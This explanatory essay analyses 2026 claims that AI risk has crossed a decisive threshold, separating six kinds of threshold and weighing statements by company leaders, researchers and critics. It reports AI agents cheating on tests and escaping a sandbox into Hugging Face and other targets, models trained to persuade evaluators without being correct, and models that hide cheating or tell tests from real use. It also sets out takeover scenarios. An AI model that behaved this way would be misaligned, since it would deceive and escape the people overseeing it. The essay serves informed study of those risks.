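# Has AI risk already crossed a decisive threshold? How claims of imminent danger are judged

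## What does it mean to say that AI risk has crossed a threshold?

In 2026 several prominent AI researchers and company heads said that the danger from AI had reached a decisive moment, or would do so within months. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, warned in September that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet within six months to a year unless companies put more work into safeguards (Veiga, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). Others deny that anything decisive has happened. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity", two academics at the University of Sydney replied that he was wrong (Riemer and Peter, *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, 2026).

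The two sides are often talking about different events. The word "singularity" is an example. According to Fortune (2026), Ray Kurzweil popularized it with a 2005 book that predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045. Altman used it to describe the present, and as good news. We can't judge whether a threshold has been crossed until we know which one the speaker means.

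### The basic terms

Most of the worry concerns AI agents rather than plain chatbots, which answer questions. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) defines an agent as a system that interacts with the world autonomously, plans ahead and pursues goals. In practice, agents run code, open accounts or write to people while a human checks on them occasionally or not at all. When journalists write that an agent has "gone rogue", they usually mean, as Veiga does, that it took some action beyond its task.

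Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A system that pursues something else is misaligned, even if nobody wanted that result. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with input from more than 100 experts, describes two ways this can happen. Developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. A system may also draw the wrong lesson from training that looked fine. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

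Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The usual explanation of how it could arrive quickly is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does further research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, therefore watches for the superhuman AI researcher, a milestone that would come shortly before superintelligence. This is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Forecasts of when AI will reach such milestones are called timelines. A careful timeline assigns probabilities to a range of dates. Many timelines rely on measurements of an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

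A timeline is unclear unless its endpoint is defined. In November 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed a batch of new forecasts on the blog thezvi under the question "Time Until What?" He listed six possible answers, ranging from AI gaining a particular ability to everyone dying. To cover the dispute of 2026, the list also needs the thresholds that companies set for themselves and the point at which too little time remains to prepare.

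### Thresholds that companies can measure

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance by a company or government, that triggers extra safeguards once a model reaches it. Such commitments usually appear in safety frameworks, which 12 companies published or updated in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. This approach assumes that models will reach the thresholds, so the significance of a crossing depends on whether the safeguards are ready.

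A capability threshold should be the easiest kind to observe because it is written down and tested for, but the tests can be inconclusive. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This left open whether the models had crossed the threshold. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may stay hidden until after release. A company can undo the crossing by restricting or withdrawing a model, unless it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), since anyone may then keep a copy. These thresholds apply to individual models, and a company may pass several of them while people remain fully able to switch its systems off.

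The second thing companies can measure is whether AI speeds up their own research. Public language about this has been especially loose. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 2025, Altman wrote that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In physics, an event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return, so readers could take him to mean a point of no return. Fortune (2025) took him to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. A laboratory that gets results sooner with AI's help could still stop using it and go back to its old pace, though losing ground to competitors would be a strong reason not to.

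A speed-up of this kind can be observed roughly, and best from inside the company. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and would not have been surprised if the true multiple was anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The start of full recursive self-improvement is even harder to identify. Mowshowitz points out that it has no single moment, though it is still useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun in earnest, with humans less and less involved and each advance bringing the next one sooner. That is far more than a twofold speed-up, but "AI has begun to improve itself" could describe either.

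### Russell's two transitions

Stuart Russell, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguishes two events that people tend to conflate in public debate. Noema magazine's editor, Gardels, set out the distinction in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* in July 2026, drawing on a podcast interview with Russell.

Russell calls the later event the loss-of-control transition. At that point, AI is so capable that "whatever its objectives are, it's going to achieve them", including objectives that people do not share, and people no longer have a say in what happens. The earlier event occurs when the time left until AI reaches that level becomes shorter than the time people need to solve the control problem, which is how to keep such powerful systems under human direction.

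Some simple arithmetic shows how odd the earlier threshold is. Let *L* be the time left until AI reaches the loss-of-control level, and *S* the time that solving control still requires. People have crossed the earlier threshold when

*L* < *S*.

If *L* is ten years and *S* is fifteen, we have already crossed the threshold, even though daily life looks no different and people can still correct or shut down every AI system for the next ten years. We would return to the safe side if governments slowed AI development enough to make *L* twenty years, or if a research breakthrough cut *S* to five.

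Time alone does not take us across the threshold. If both efforts go as expected, then after a year *L* is nine and *S* is fourteen, and the shortfall is still five years. The shortfall grows when capabilities arrive sooner than expected, or when *L* shrinks by a year and *S* does not because nobody did the work. According to Russell, the second is happening at the companies, whose staff admit that they do not know how to solve the control problem and are not really working on it, because they have to release the next version before a competitor does. Taken literally, that is too strong, since Bengio and colleagues describe several active lines of research on preventing misalignment and on managing systems that may be misaligned. But they also call alignment an open scientific problem, so Russell's worry about the relative pace of the two efforts still stands.

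No one could directly observe the crossing of this threshold, which Russell calls "much more difficult to perceive" than the later one. This is because *L* is a forecast, and *S* is a guess about how long it will take to solve a problem that may have no solution. Anyone who says that we have passed the threshold is comparing two uncertain quantities and can offer at most a probability.

According to the Noema headline, AI has entered the loss-of-control transition, and Gardels writes in the article that, in Russell's view, the technology has now crossed the threshold that scientists long feared. But the article never quotes Russell saying that people have lost control. In the quoted sentences, he describes the transition in general terms, says it is not a sharp one, and then discusses what comes "before that loss-of-control transition happens". He is referring to that earlier point, the time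 shortfall, when he says, "Most of the people I talk to say we have already passed that point," and he is reporting their opinion. Gardels may still be summarizing a longer conversation fairly.

If the headline is right, it is too late to halt AI development, and anyone who tried to stop or redirect the systems in question would fail. If Russell's acquaintances are right, people can still stop, and slowing down is one of the two things that would reverse the crossing. Their claim is then an argument for acting, while the headline is closer to an argument for despair. The two claims also require different evidence. Gardels treats an incident of that July, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face, as the old theoretical worry come true. Such an incident may shorten one's estimate of *L*, but it has almost nothing to do with *S*, which the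 comparison also requires.

### What "control" refers to

Even the later transition is hard to define. In November 2026 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote of being very worried that humanity might no longer be in control of its future "within 3-12 months". In the replies that Mowshowitz reproduces, a pseudonymous commenter, j⧉nus, asked what people mean by this and whether they have something concrete in mind, such as an AI that prevents humans from shutting it down. Another pseudonymous commenter, roon, who works at OpenAI, agreed that the phrase was confusing and wrote that some people use it as a euphemism for total human extinction, while others use it to mean something milder, like gradual disempowerment.

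Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could lose their influence little by little, without any hostile act by a machine. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known version, by Kulveit and colleagues, in which the economy, culture and the state each drift away from what people want as AI takes over more functions, until humans can no longer meaningfully command resources or affect outcomes. Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction between active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. A forecast that either is three to twelve months away is startling, but the two call for different evidence and quite different remedies.

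Official definitions of loss of control differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) say that by this wording, loss of control arguably happens already. Their example is a coding system that wiped an entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues use a far stricter definition, reserving the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Restoring a deleted database is much easier than that. The claim that "we have already lost control of AI" may therefore be true under the European definition but far from true under the international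 one.

Stix and colleagues went through 130 works in search of what researchers actually fear. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage; four of the 12 ended in human extinction. They propose three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage and is hard to contain, though possible. It starts at losses of roughly $1.4 billion, a figure they adapt from a US government assessment of national risks.
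- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, such as extinction.

Part of their motive is the fear that false alarms over deviations will teach the public to ignore warnings about the rest. The danger figure is a little arbitrary, as they more or less concede, because economic loss is a crude measure of how hard an event is to stop. But anyone using the scale does have to choose which level they mean.

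Chin and colleagues instead define control from the human side, as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, one group may lose control while another keeps it, and losing control over a small matter need not mean losing it over a large one. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if the food supply is disrupted badly enough. They conclude that the potential for loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time, with AI far short of superintelligence. That seems correct, but it limits the definition's help in deciding whether something decisive happened in 2026. The definition is still useful because it requires anyone who announces a loss of control to specify who lost it and over what.

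For the threshold in the list below, loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or redirect AI systems. It is doubtful whether people would notice, because several of the abilities that could bring it about, such as deceiving people and evading oversight, would also help AI systems hide it. The clearest sign would be the one j⧉nus suggested, a failed attempt to shut a system down, but it would appear only once somebody tried. Safety researchers hope that a warning shot, a limited incident that reveals the larger danger, will come first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) presents a framework for spotting such incidents and bringing them to policymakers in time.

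### The point of no return and the visible catastrophe

Mowshowitz describes the point of no return as the time after which, for practical purposes, human decisions can no longer change how things play out. It can come later than the loss of control, because people may still be able to regain control at first, even if doing so is extremely difficult. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its scheme for responding to incidents on this distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". Conceivably, the point of no return could also come before the loss of control, if people could still switch off each single system but had become so dependent on all of them, or so trapped in rivalry, that no one ever would. It does not have to end in extinction. Where regaining control is impossible, the same paper includes outcomes that range from a dystopia to the complete marginalisation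 of humanity, locked in indefinitely.

By definition, nobody can undo the crossing of a decisive threshold, and probably nobody would see it happen. The forum essay *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* makes this point in its title. Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that an AI takeover might happen before economic growth accelerates, in which case anyone who waited for the growth figures would have waited too long.

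A visible catastrophe is the only threshold that everyone would recognise on the day it was crossed. It could range from a disaster that survivors recover from to human extinction, and it could come at almost any point in the sequence. For example, Veiga describes the danger of criminals using AI to create and spread a deadly disease, which would be a catastrophe even if every AI system did as its user asked. An early disaster might also prevent a later one. Russell told Noema that the head of one AI company does not expect governments to step in before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive regards that as the best case, because the alternative is a bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later.

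### A threshold for society as a whole

A research programme at Oxford applies the idea of a threshold to society rather than to AI systems. *Silicon Boundaries* (Thomä and Caldecott, 2026) defines these boundaries as thresholds where the benefits of AI and related technologies no longer outweigh their contribution to societal instability. They are modelled on the planetary boundaries of environmental science, the limits beyond which damage to the climate or to ecosystems may become irreversible. *Silicon Boundaries* sorts more than thirty candidate boundaries into nine categories, including information integrity, economic participation, mental and physical health, and financial stability. "Loss of human control" is one item under political stability.

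Thomä and Caldecott write that society "may already have crossed" some of these boundaries, temporarily or permanently. No one can check yet, because they have not set a value for any of the boundaries. Their comparison with climate change has only question marks opposite 1.5°C of warming. Any value they set would also change over time, because the boundaries move outward when regulation and institutions grow stronger and inward when they weaken, as Thomä explains in the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026). People can also shift Russell's earlier transition by what they do. A society could cross several of these boundaries with perfectly obedient AI, which is not true of the thresholds in the 2026 dispute, so the boundaries are not on the list.

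### The six thresholds

| No. | Threshold | Crossed when | Could anyone see it at the time? | Could people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability threshold | A model reaches a level of dangerous ability that a company or government set in advance | Usually, through tests, though these may only fail to rule it out | Yes, by restricting or withdrawing the model, unless its weights are public |
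| 2 | Research speed-up | AI measurably speeds up AI research | Roughly, and best from inside the company | Yes in principle, at a cost in competition |
| 3 | Time shortfall | The time left before loss of control becomes shorter than the time needed to solve control | No; it rests on two uncertain estimates | Yes, by slowing AI or by solving control faster |
| 4 | Loss of control | People can no longer correct, stop or redirect AI systems | Perhaps only when an attempt to stop one fails | Sometimes, at extreme cost |
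| 5 | Point of no return | Human decisions can no longer change the outcome | Probably not | No, by definition |
| 6 | Visible catastrophe | Harm occurs on a scale that no one can miss | Yes | In part, if people survive it |

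## Who says the threshold is behind us or months away, and why?

Most of the prominent warnings of 2026 are about events that the speakers think people can still prevent. When a speaker says we have already crossed a threshold, it is usually the research speed-up (threshold 2) or the time shortfall (threshold 3). The speakers describe loss of control and catastrophe as future events, and nearly always as conditional ones.

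### Claims before September 2026

Altman made the best-known early claim in June 2025, when he wrote that the takeoff had started. Fortune took him to mean threshold 2 and to be pleased about it.

Amodei sounded more worried in January 2026. In a 38-page essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed, he wrote that humanity was entering "a rite of passage" and was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power". This is hard to match to any of the six thresholds, since no particular event would show that the rite had begun. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote more concretely that AI models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Outsiders can at least ask the companies to document this.

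In July, 1,224 employees of the companies that build the most capable models signed an open letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* on thezvi. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities then accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They thus treat threshold 2 as possibly near and threshold 4 as a possible consequence, but give no date for either. They asked the US government to help prepare the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz points out that people could sign without sharing any particular view of the risk. The letter shows that many insiders expect an acceleration soon and think it might go badly, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is.

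### The September warnings

Several more warnings came within one week in September. On the 6th, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay, "An Alien Mind". According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he wrote that OpenAI's internal results had made him more confident that the current pace of progress could extend into recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement is the stronger version of threshold 2, and he described it as a future possibility.

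Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a thread on X, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces. Coxon had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days.

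Coxon's most alarming claim was that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That would be an extreme case of visible catastrophe (threshold 6). But he gave no probability, and he was describing what other people think might happen. He added that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private, which outsiders cannot check. He also did not treat the outcome as settled. He was optimistic about coordination, thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between US companies more achievable, and suggested that preventing a global race might require something as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models.

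Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, supported part of this account. He wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He was still working at Anthropic when he wrote this, contrary to some reports that he had resigned too. Financial Express notes that the figure is his own, not an official Anthropic estimate.

A 10% chance over ten years averages about 1% a year, but Hubinger does not think the risk is spread evenly. In a second post, he said that the risk from present models is low. He worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had thought. His estimate therefore concerns threshold 6, and nearly all of the danger he sees depends on superintelligence arriving before anyone has worked out how to align it. He thinks Anthropic is trying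 its best but has no plan yet for solving that problem and is not clearly on track to do so.

*AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026), published on 9 September by Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, warns that recent cybersecurity incidents have given people "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". This is a claim about threshold 4, but only about a preview of it. OpenAI regained control of its agents, so the incident falls short of the strict definition in the report Bengio leads. He is describing a warning shot and the direction in which things are heading, without giving a date or probability.

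### What Amodei wrote

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. Its most quoted passage begins with the July incident, in which, by his account, a swarm of OpenAI's agents behaved like a fanatically devoted collective and attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. Because capabilities were advancing so fast, he worried that within six to 12 months a swarm like this might be able to seize control of "the entire internet" by building a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that would be hard to remove. He thought the damage might run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Tom's Guide prints the sentence in full in *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*.

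Amodei's worry is that a swarm could have this ability by then. He gave no probability for that, and he did not predict that a swarm would use it. The Tom's Guide headline presented the ability as an event, with the world possibly "6–12 months away from AI swarms completely taking over the internet". Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, still describes an ability but shortens the period to half a year in his opening paragraph. Counted from the day of publication, Amodei's window runs from March to September 2027.

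His claim is closest to threshold 1 because he is describing a level of dangerous ability. If a swarm used that ability, the result would be a visible catastrophe (threshold 6). On Stix and colleagues' proposed scale, it would be at least a bounded loss of control, because hundreds of billions of dollars in losses is far above the minimum for that level. It would not necessarily end human control over AI.

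His other main concern was recursive self-improvement. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, he wrote that it was already "starting to happen" across the industry, though not yet fully autonomously. This is the only place where he said something had already begun, and he meant the weaker form of threshold 2.

Amodei's proposed remedy implies that he thinks the threshold is still ahead of us. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) quotes him saying that the risk would fall greatly if slowing down bought "even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability" and companies used the time to advance alignment. In the terms of Russell's comparison, he wants to lengthen *L*, the time left, and use the extra time to finish the work that makes up *S*. He asked for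 pacing rather than a pause, and TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he thought a worldwide agreement to pause was unlikely.

In a follow-up essay, Amodei wrote that the risks depend heavily on what the people who build and govern AI choose, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz quotes this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on thezvi, and complains that Amodei asserts the optimistic part more than he argues for it. The complaint matters because an extra year or two helps a great deal if alignment is two years from a solution, but much less if it is fifteen years away.

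Altman replied that he agreed about the need to pace the frontier, and Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right," but neither gave a date.

Others used stronger language but still attached conditions. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who researches AI, told CBS News, in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, that the chance of losing control was "way above 50%". His estimate covered the next few decades and assumed a completely unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots. In the same article, Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says that the companies cannot align or control even today's AI. Of the September speakers, he came closest to placing threshold 4 in the present, but he also demanded that the situation not continue, which assumes that people can still change it.

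The warnings are numerous but not fully independent. Coxon and Amodei both rely on the Hugging Face incident, while Hubinger, Pachocki and the signatories of the July letter rely on the automation of research. Most of them work for OpenAI or Anthropic, or recently did. Insiders see unreleased results, which is a good reason to listen to them, but outsiders have to take those results on trust.

At least one outsider changed their mind because of public evidence. In *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026), a writer at The Intrinsic Perspective describes growing more sceptical of AI after using GPT-4 regularly, then reversing that view over the summer. The writer cites AI's solutions to several great open problems in mathematics, what the writer counts as at least 20 felonies committed by rogue AIs, and companies' decision to begin training models whose reasoning people cannot read.

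### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano gave the most complete version of the case in the Hinton Lectures, three talks in Toronto that began on 9 November. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots usable, and headed safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but spoke for himself.

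Christiano told the audience that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In such a takeover, he says, AI systems would pursue their own goals and be in charge on Earth, as humans are today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. This is the strictest form of threshold 4 and, in practice, threshold 5 as well. He sees meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months, though he places much of the risk later.

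His argument, from the lectures and an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, has six steps:

1. AI automates AI research, because companies are trying to hand over the work that their engineers now do.
2. Capabilities jump, because each improvement speeds up the next.
3. Training rewards high scores, which produces systems that want high scores and will cheat to get them.
4. No known fix is dependable. When developers penalise cheating, the systems sometimes learn to hide it better.
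5. A takeover becomes possible once such systems are far more capable than people and have a reason to push them aside.
6. Stopping midway is hard, because the companies' security is too weak to keep a dangerous system from leaking or being stolen.

The first step rests partly on observation. Christiano cited a test of freelance jobs that take about 10 hours each. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said that AI systems did less than 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and now manage about 40%. He also argued that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than the previous decade had. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he then extended the argument to AI research, asking what would happen if machine learning went the same way.

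The analogy is reasonable but loose. Christiano concedes that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, whereas a new idea about training may need a long and expensive experiment. But he notes that automating AI research attracts far more money and attention than mathematics does. He also relies on METR's estimate of how much progress at Anthropic has sped up.

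The second step is extrapolation. Christiano says there is "really no evidence" that progress will slow within four years, and thinks another ten years' worth of progress is reasonably likely before it does. He argues that if the period since 2018 is any guide, there could be billions of AI systems in four years that outperform the best humans at everything. But a lack of evidence for a slowdown is weaker than evidence against one. He puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, based on data in which he has low confidence. His own estimate therefore leaves roughly a one-in-three chance that this step fails.

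The third and fourth steps have the best support from observed behaviour. In the Hugging Face incident, agents in a security test cheated to get a good score and ended up controlling the computers running their evaluation. It is still uncertain whether stronger systems will behave the same way, and whether the fixes, which Christiano calls promising but partial, will improve in time.

The largest gap in Christiano's argument is between cheating and takeover. Rob Wiblin's team at 80,000 Hours, which republished the lectures, summarises him as saying that the incident followed almost the same arc as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. According to Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano*, he argues that the conflict escalates as a system that keeps running into restrictions comes to regard them, and the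 people who impose them, as obstacles to its goal. This mechanism is plausible, but the agents in July did not display it.

Even Mowshowitz, who largely agrees with Christiano, thinks many people will disagree with Christiano on this point. In his commentary on the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he lists ways a stronger version of the incident could still end well. The AI might get its reward and not care about keeping control, it might hold back because of the consequences, or people might notice before the damage became irreversible.

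In the fifth step, Christiano has to show that AI would win such a conflict as well as start one. His second lecture covers the advantages he expects AI to have in hacking, politics and persuasion, robots and drones, and new weapons. Companies and states would also find it risky to do without AI while their rivals used it, so AI would be harder to switch off. AI systems already carry out complex cyberattacks, but the rest of this step concerns systems that do not exist yet.

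The sixth step is a judgement about institutions. If a company built a very powerful system and delayed its release after seeing that it was dangerous, Christiano thinks there is a good chance that the system, or the techniques behind it, would leak or be stolen. The company would then be racing the thief, and Mowshowitz adds that the thief would probably be less careful. Christiano also doubts that companies' methods of assessing risk are mature enough to detect problems in time. He concludes that developers should probably slow down now, before the dangerous system exists, and use the time to build the security that would let them stop later.

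### What his numbers refer to

Christiano says he has no quantitative model and that any figure is "an expression of someone's subjective opinion". He has still given several figures, for different events and under different conditions.

| Event | Period | Condition | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic loss of control (September estimate) | One year | None reported | 4% | Infobae |
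| Catastrophic loss of control (September estimate) | Three years | None reported | 15% | Infobae |
| AI takeover | None stated | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | "Something like a coin flip" | Christiano |
| Superintelligence | One year | The current trajectory continues without slowing | About one in three | thezvi |
| Loss of control | One year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% | thezvi |
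| Loss of control | One year | Full speed, without precautions that significantly slow developers down | Significantly more than 10% | thezvi |

The one-in-three figure is for the arrival of superintelligence and the coin flip is for a takeover, so neither is a forecast that AI will probably take over within a year. Christiano hopes the chance of a takeover is much lower than 50%, because he does not expect developers to take the fastest path. He still calls the risk "exceptionally high", even assuming realistic policy responses.

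The figures are roughly consistent. If both conditions held, the chance that developers build superintelligence within a year and that a takeover follows would be half of one-third, or about 17%. That agrees with "significantly more than 10%", although the two conditions are not quite the same and the takeover might come after the year ended.

Christiano's one-year estimate has more than doubled since September. He attributes the recent change to AI's performance in mathematics and computer science, and to the reports about Anthropic's pace. His views have moved further over a longer period. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave a 15% chance that AI could build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that would capture a star's energy, by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040. That is a different milestone, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but he now says his most obvious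 mistake has been to expect slower progress.

### Is anyone saying that it is already too late?

None of the speakers above says that the point of no return (threshold 5) has passed. Christiano devoted his third lecture to reducing the risk. His argument implies that the practical deadline could come well before a takeover, because a decision to stop may no longer achieve much once a company has built a system that it can neither control nor protect from theft. He thinks that moment is still ahead of us too.

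Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes a conditional claim. In Persuasion's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, he says that if anyone builds AI better than the best human at every mental task, the most likely outcome is that everybody on the planet dies. He is far more pessimistic than Amodei about what follows superintelligence, but he leaves open whether anyone will build it.

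In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, argues that global coordination around safe AI use is no longer plausible. He is still fairly optimistic about the outcome, and puts the probability of doom at only 5%, because he hopes that well-aligned AI systems will band together against harmful ones.

The claims that something is already behind us refer to the research speed-up and to the shortage of time that Russell's acquaintances believe in, and people could still reverse both. The Noema headline goes further, but Russell's quoted words do not. Some people may privately believe that the point of no return has passed, but they would have little reason to resign in public, sign a letter or lecture about what to do next, so public statements are a poor guide to how many hold this view.

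## Who disagrees, and why?

Two days after Coxon resigned, Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, told the public to stop worrying that AI would wipe out humanity by 2030 (Marcus, 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). But he also defended Coxon against smears, and Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes him calling Coxon's account of the two companies disconcerting and plausible. He disagrees with Coxon about timing, because he thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do anytime soon.

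Many serious critics accept that AI can do great harm, and several want more regulation, but they deny that loss of control (threshold 4) is close. Their reasons differ considerably.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have developed the fullest alternative. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed society. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people adopt rather than something like a separate species, not that its effects are minor. They offer this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it.

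The prediction depends on three stages, which the legal review site Jotwell illustrates with a legal example. Building a better language model is invention, using it to power a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool in large numbers is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most recent advances in generative AI count as invention, with a little innovation, and that diffusion has a long way to go.

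Headlines about AI mostly concern the first stage, because benchmarks test models. In his slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses that there is a big gap between models and products, and that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to trail technical ability by decades, because institutions and regulators limit how fast it can happen. A hospital can't let a model prescribe drugs as soon as it passes a medical exam. The hospital first needs approval, insurance and new procedures, and each delay gives people a chance to find faults.

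If this is right, AI gains power only as people give it power, one use at a time, and they can stop when something goes wrong. A course page from Aalborg University summarizes the conclusion as being that the effects will unfold over decades and that existing institutions are sufficient to keep humans in control. Narayanan and Kapoor followed the essay with *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which clears up misreadings of the essay and compares it with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a rapid takeover. They have also renamed their newsletter after the essay and planned to finish a book on it in late 2026, for publication in 2027.

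Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treats whether AI is normal as the fundamental question of the debate. One published rebuttal, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay it rebuts is popular because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong. A better reply is that danger can arise before anyone outside an AI company adopts a system. Most of the September warnings concern systems at that stage. In the July incident, according to Singal in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another in a training environment. They broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI didn't notice until Hugging Face told it.

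The companies also adopt their own inventions almost at once, so slow diffusion does little to delay the research speed-up (threshold 2). Elsewhere, adoption has been faster than the essay might suggest. Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that by July 2026 the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had been growing at an annualised rate of 700% for six months. But the kind of diffusion Narayanan and Kapoor care about most is people putting AI in charge of something important, and revenue doesn't measure that.

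Their argument therefore works well against the idea that AI could take over the economy and the state within a few months, but less well against the risk of a laboratory accident. Events after July partly support them, because OpenAI, an existing institution, made ordinary corrections. It regained control, and Singal reports that it later held back a model over safety concerns. But the victim raised the first alarm, and that is not much to rely on if the next swarm is more capable.

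### Four reasons why it could take longer

Rob Wiblin, whose team republished Christiano's lectures, takes the danger seriously. He says the evidence of 2026 led him to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever human minds can, about a year sooner. He would be shocked if companies fully automated AI research in 2026, but finds it imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028. He also thinks the benefits of slowing down are starting to outweigh the costs. But he still sees a very real chance that the process will take until the mid-2030s, for four reasons he recorded on 3 July, before the Hugging Face incident.

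**Nobody knows how many skills AI needs for recursive self-improvement.** Writing code is only part of AI research, and staff spend less of their time on it as AI takes it over. Recursive self-improvement might require the insight of a superstar researcher, or huge numbers of fast, fairly good researchers might be enough. Anthropic ran a small test of this by asking whether its model would have suggested a better research direction than its staff took. The model did better in 64% of cases picked because the staff had gone wrong, but in only 20% of cases where the staff thought they had chosen well. Even 20% could be valuable if somebody can pick out the good suggestions. Wiblin does not claim to know how this will turn out.

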